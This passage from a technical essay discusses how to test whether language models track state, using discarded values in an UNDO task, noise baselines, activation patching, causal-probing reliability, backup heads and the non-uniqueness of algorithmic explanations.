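Whether a value has been discarded depends on which questions may follow. Chattaraj and Raj used the same streams of updates to ask for either the latest or the first value of each key. The first value is irrelevant only when the question is about the latest. In a real conversation, a user who has changed a booking may later ask for the original time, so by the strict definition of state, the original time is still part of the state. A tester therefore needs to limit the possible questions in advance.

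For an AI agent that uses tools, the state also includes the world outside the conversation. If an agent deletes a file as part of a plan and then abandons the plan, the file is still missing, so a correct next step may depend on the abandoned branch. Removing the deletion from the conversation without restoring the file would mislead the agent about its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend saving the state of the environment partway through a task, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting the agent continue from there.

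Even a saved state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five copies restored from the same save always agreed, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saves had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined the failures, and restoring it removed every difference. Agreement between copies therefore doesn't show that a save is complete, so a tester also needs to compare a restored run, with its history unedited, to the original.

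### A baseline for sampling noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p on the original and q on a paired copy. Two independent answers, one to each version, differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.9, this is 18 per cent, although the edit had no effect. A naive sensitivity rate would count all of it as sensitivity. To correct for this, the tester can run each version twice and measure how often a version disagrees with itself. The average over the two versions is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it from the rate above leaves

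(p − q)².

If the edit reduces accuracy on a question from 90 to 80 per cent, answers to the two versions differ 26 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 25 per cent. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to detect a moderate effect. Comparing the two accuracies directly shows the full 10-point difference, though it still takes about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level.

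The squared difference is more useful across many questions, because gains on some can't cancel out losses on others.

A tester who can read the model's probabilities directly, as Shnaidman did, does not need to sample repeatedly. Setting the sampling temperature to zero also reduces variation, because the model then always picks its most likely token. But models on a company's servers may still give varying answers at that setting, so testers still need to run the unedited input repeatedly.

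## What the results can establish about internal computation

Tests with discarded values can support claims ranging from the modest "this model got this sequence wrong" to the ambitious "this model toggles". Stronger claims require different evidence, not just more test sequences.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs on these pairs | Its two answers differ although the correct answer is the same | The change may have altered the correct answer |
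| It departs from the correct function at a certain rate | A random sample from a stated distribution, with an error margin | The rate may be different on other sequences |
| An internal variable carries the value to the answer | Changing the variable changes the answer as predicted, and control changes don't | The intervention may have changed something else |
| The model runs a particular algorithm | The algorithm predicts the effect of changing each of its variables, including on new inputs, better than its rivals do | Another algorithm may fit equally well |

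Zhou's sensitivity rate of 38 per cent supports the claim that the model errs. The conclusion that the model toggles is a claim about its algorithm, and the experiment provides no evidence from inside the model to support it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends matching claims to evidence, using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first level, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactual, is about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, if editing one layer changes whether a language model refuses requests, that layer affects refusals under the tested conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism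 or work the same way on new prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models impossible to verify without controlled data. The effect of changing an input bit is easy to verify, however, because a network with fixed weights and no random sampling can process the same sequence again with only that bit changed. This gives an exact answer to the counterfactual question for that sequence.

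### Two memories that no input test can separate

Two hand-built memories for the UNDO task differ in whether stored bits move. A shifting stack always keeps the current bit in cell 1. Each write moves the stored bits down one cell and puts the new bit in cell 1, and each UNDO moves them back up. A depth-indexed store, as in the slot design of Sarrof and colleagues, counts the depth and reads the slot with that number, without moving any bits.

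| Instruction | Stack: cells 1, 2 | Store: slots 1, 2 | Store's depth count | Answer to a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write 1 | 1, – | 1, – | 1 | 1 |
| write 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| UNDO | 1, – | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

At depth d, slots 1 to d of the store hold the same bits as cells d to 1 of the stack. Every write and UNDO preserves this match, so the two memories give the same answer to every legal sequence of any length. Both therefore pass every test on inputs, including those with discarded and live values.

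An experimenter can tell the stack from the store by inverting the content of cell 1 or slot 1 just after "write 0". In the stack, this changes the answer to an immediate read but not to a read after the UNDO. In the store, it changes the answer after the UNDO but not the immediate one.

In a trained network, the cells have no labels. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. The coding of the values is also unknown, since a network could store every bit inverted and invert it again at the read. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves more generally that relabelling the values of hidden variables by any one-to-one rule, and adjusting the mechanisms to match, leaves the observable behaviour unchanged,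 even under interventions on the observed variables.

Both memories maintain a stack in the abstract sense, because each holds the same list of live bits and updates it by the same rules. Only the shifting memory erases cancelled bits, so the difference matters if the claim is that the model erases them, but not if the claim is only that it maintains a stack.

### Interventions that change too much or too little

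Editing activations to change one quantity may also change others, or may not fully change the intended one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The model had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The verb must agree in number (singular or plural) with the subject, "boy", not the nearer noun, "keys". A good intervention on the subject's number should leave the other noun's number unchanged.

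The team trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, that played no part in the interventions. They used these probes to define three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Completeness* (C) measures how fully the intervention changed its target. If the aim is to make the subject plural, C is the probability that the probe then assigns to "plural".
- *Selectivity* (S) measures how well the intervention preserved other properties. It is 1 minus the shift in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible shift.
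- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S).

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero because its completeness is close to zero.

Canby and colleagues compared two kinds of intervention. Counterfactual methods replace one value of a property with another, such as singular with plural, while concept removal tries to erase the property. The table gives each method's final-layer scores at its most reliable setting.

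| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces the value (nonlinear) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replaces the value (nonlinear) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property (linear) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
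| RLACE | Removes the property (linear) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer.

The most informative comparison is between AlterRep and INLP, because they used the same classifiers in this study. AlterRep, which moved the activation to the opposite value, had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for INLP, which deleted the information. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the subject to plural corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", while no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

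Part of the gap may come from the measurement. The validation probes were never trained on activations without a number, so they might have given confident predictions even if the information was gone. But Jiang's retrained probes could usually still detect a property after a deletion, so incomplete removal is a real problem, at least when the experimenter deletes only one direction.

In a test with discarded values, low selectivity can make a correct model look faulty. If an edit to the cancelled bit also disturbs the live bit beneath it, the answer may change even though the model ignores cancelled bits. Low completeness can hide a real dependence on the cancelled bit. An experimenter can check for both problems with validation probes for the cancelled bit, each live bit and the depth, but these cover only the properties the experimenter thought to include. Changing the bit in the input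 sequence avoids both problems, because the experimenter controls exactly which symbols change.

A newer method does without the probe that guides the edit. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the model's own output instead. Let m be the logit of the desired word minus the logit of the original word, such as "lock" and "locks". The method repeatedly moves the activation h in the direction that increases m fastest:

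h_{k+1} = h_k + α ∇m(h_k),

where α is the step size and ∇m is the gradient of m. On sentences from the same collection, its reliability was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 for the much smaller Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. It was not the best on every task. On one test of a more complex grammatical construction, it scored 0.63 with Llama, below all three of its rivals.

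This method reliably changes a model's answer, but it is not a good test of what the model normally uses. In the final layer, m is a linear function of h with a constant gradient d, so each step increases m by α‖d‖², whatever the earlier layers computed. With enough steps, the desired word must overtake the original one. In the UNDO task, the same procedure could turn a 0 into a 1 in a model that keeps a stack, one that toggles or one that guesses, so the changed answer is not evidence that the model depends on the property. To get such evidence, the experimenter has to choose the edit without reference to the answer, for example by copying an activation from the other member of a pair.

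### Activations the model never produces

Copying activations, known as activation patching, can also mislead if its assumptions are false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three: the chosen components account for every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route, and the measured output reflects the property of interest.

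A patch is most likely to switch on an inactive route if it creates an activation unlike any the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's normal activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. An experimenter who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce some activations outside the normal region for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

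For example, if an experimenter copies a depth count of three into a run where the depth-indexed store has only two writes, the store will read an empty third slot. Its answer then shows how it handles an impossible state, which may have little to do with how it handles an UNDO.

Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved activations away from their usual distribution. This shift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. In harmful cases, the patch activates a hidden pathway, and the answer can change as the experimenter's hypothesis predicts but for a different reason. To reduce this risk, the team added a penalty for unnatural activations while learning which part of the activation to swap. In a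 language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to their usual distribution without reducing the accuracy of the swaps.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score responses, includes a simpler check. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average normal one, relative to the usual variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and by default flags distances above 2. That threshold looks far too low for activations with many dimensions. If normal activations follow a bell curve in n dimensions, their typical distance is about √n. In 64 dimensions that is 8, so the check would flag nearly all normal activations. A better threshold would come from unpatched runs, such as the distance that only 1 per cent of normal activations exceed.

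Paired sequences reduce the risk of creating an unnatural state but don't remove it. Copying a recurrent network's entire memory from the other run always produces a natural state, but the result is trivial. Copying a smaller part is more informative but also more likely to create an unnatural mixture. As a control, the experimenter can copy the same part from a run with the same stack and cancelled bit but a different arrangement of ignores. If the answer changes just as often, the mixing is probably the cause.

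### Backup components

A network can also have a spare route that takes over when an experimenter disables the main one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known example in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. But deleting all three changed the logit gap between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

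To find backup heads, the team measured the effect of deleting each remaining head, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. Deleting a backup should have a larger effect when the main heads are missing. When heads were ranked by this increase, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Other three-head deletions that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

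Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of one component at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their own method works only if the experimenter already knows the main components. Adding the heads it found to the known circuit reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so part of the mechanism was still missing.

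Backup heads could hide a model's dependence on a discarded value when heads are deleted one at a time. Suppose that head P passes a discarded bit to the output, and head Q passes it on only when P is inactive. Deleting either head leaves the answer unchanged, which might suggest that neither matters. Copying P's activation from the paired run would reveal the dependence, because P would stay active but carry the opposite bit. Changing the bit in the input would also reveal it, because the new value would reach both heads. An unchanged answer after a deletion is therefore weaker evidence of insensitivity than an unchanged answer after a swap or a change to the input.

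### When many algorithms fit the same network

Even perfect interventions may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The team found 85 parts of the network that could each reproduce its answers alone. On average, each part allowed about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

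They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, in which every swap had exactly the predicted effect, and these included matches for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but generally not to one.

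Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about alignment maps. An alignment map is a one-to-one function that translates a network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold an algorithm's variables. The experimenter swaps a coordinate between two runs, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the map can be any such function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under these conditions:

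- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some activation in each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The theorem works partly because no two inputs share an activation. A flexible enough map can therefore perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network, by effectively identifying the input, calculating what the algorithm would do and choosing an activation that produces the required output.

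Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they used sentences like the one about Mary and John to test untrained language models, which have random weights and can't do the task. Nonlinear maps still made the swaps match the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

Restricting the map to linear functions has drawbacks as a solution. Sutter and colleagues note growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which linear maps could miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also mislead by combining causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the experimenter is looking for. With a more flexible map, the subject's gender could appear to control whether a verb was singular or plural.

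A better safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map performed poorly, which suggests that it had fit particular names rather than a general mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their reply on this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under loose enough rules almost any physical object implements any program. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements an algorithm under a contrived map, but they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to build the map.

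Méloux and colleagues reply more pragmatically that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable when the rival explanations agree about everything of interest, but less helpful if one predicts that a model will handle twenty UNDOs and another predicts that it won't.

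For the UNDO task, an experimenter could fit a map on stacks of up to four bits and test it on stacks of five to eight. Repeating this with an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from the map itself. As with tests on inputs, the sequences should include ones where the candidate rules disagree.

Even with non-identifiability, a discarded-value test can rule out an exact algorithm from the network's answers alone. An alignment map is one-to-one, so translating an activation into the new coordinates and back without a swap leaves it unchanged, and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, no map can make the network an exact implementation of the stack rule.

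### Is state tracking all or nothing?

A model might retrieve the right earlier value and still be influenced by the cancelled one. Whether such a model tracks state depends on how strict the definition is.

The strict definition applies the idea of state to the model's own behaviour. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a system's "causal states", the smallest summary of its past sufficient to predict its future. If a cancelled bit affects a model's later answers, the model's causal states must include that bit, so they differ from the task's states.

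Small failures can also accumulate. If each UNDO has an independent 1 per cent chance of permanently corrupting the memory, the probability that it is still intact after 100 UNDOs is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A model can also get a partial score without tracking state, since a shortcut could answer up to about 90 per cent of Zhou's ordinary sequences correctly.

No physical system passes the strict test at every depth and length. A laptop's stack also fails when it runs out of memory, and few people would conclude that the laptop has no stack. The definition must therefore at least state the range of depths and lengths it covers.

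A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide how similar two models are. Suppose a model's log odds of answering 1 are

L = 3a + wb,

where a is the restored bit and b is the cancelled bit, each coded as +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. The model answers 1 if L is positive and 0 if it is negative.

| Weight w on the cancelled bit | Answers that change with b | Shift in L from changing b | Shift in L from changing a |
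|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 2.9 | 0% | 5.8 | 6 |
| 3.1 | 100% | 6.2 | 6 |

The sensitivity rate jumps from 0 to 100 per cent between the last two rows, although the mechanism barely changes. The models in the second and third rows pass the strict test on their answers but fail it on their probabilities. If the model with w = 1 sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would be right 98 per cent of the time when the bits matched and 88 per cent when they differed.

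Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar problem outside state tracking. In their example, a network follows a simple algorithm for comparing objects, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. The simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it predicts most of the network's behaviour and lets researchers call the exception a mistake.

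For state tracking, this suggests judging a description by whether it predicts errors on new sequences. If a model is always right when it has to store up to five bits and fails beyond that, "a stack with five levels" is an exact description and predicts which sequences the model will get wrong. "A stack that works 95 per cent of the time" is less useful unless the errors are scattered at random. A precise description of a limited memory may also be better than a percentage for Zhou's two-layer model, which did about as well on ordinary sequences as a memory for two bits.

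The right standard also depends on the purpose. If a cancelled payment must never go through, one failing pair is enough to reject a system. A researcher who studies how a network learns to ignore cancelled values needs a graded measure, because w could fall from 2.9 to zero during training without changing any answers.
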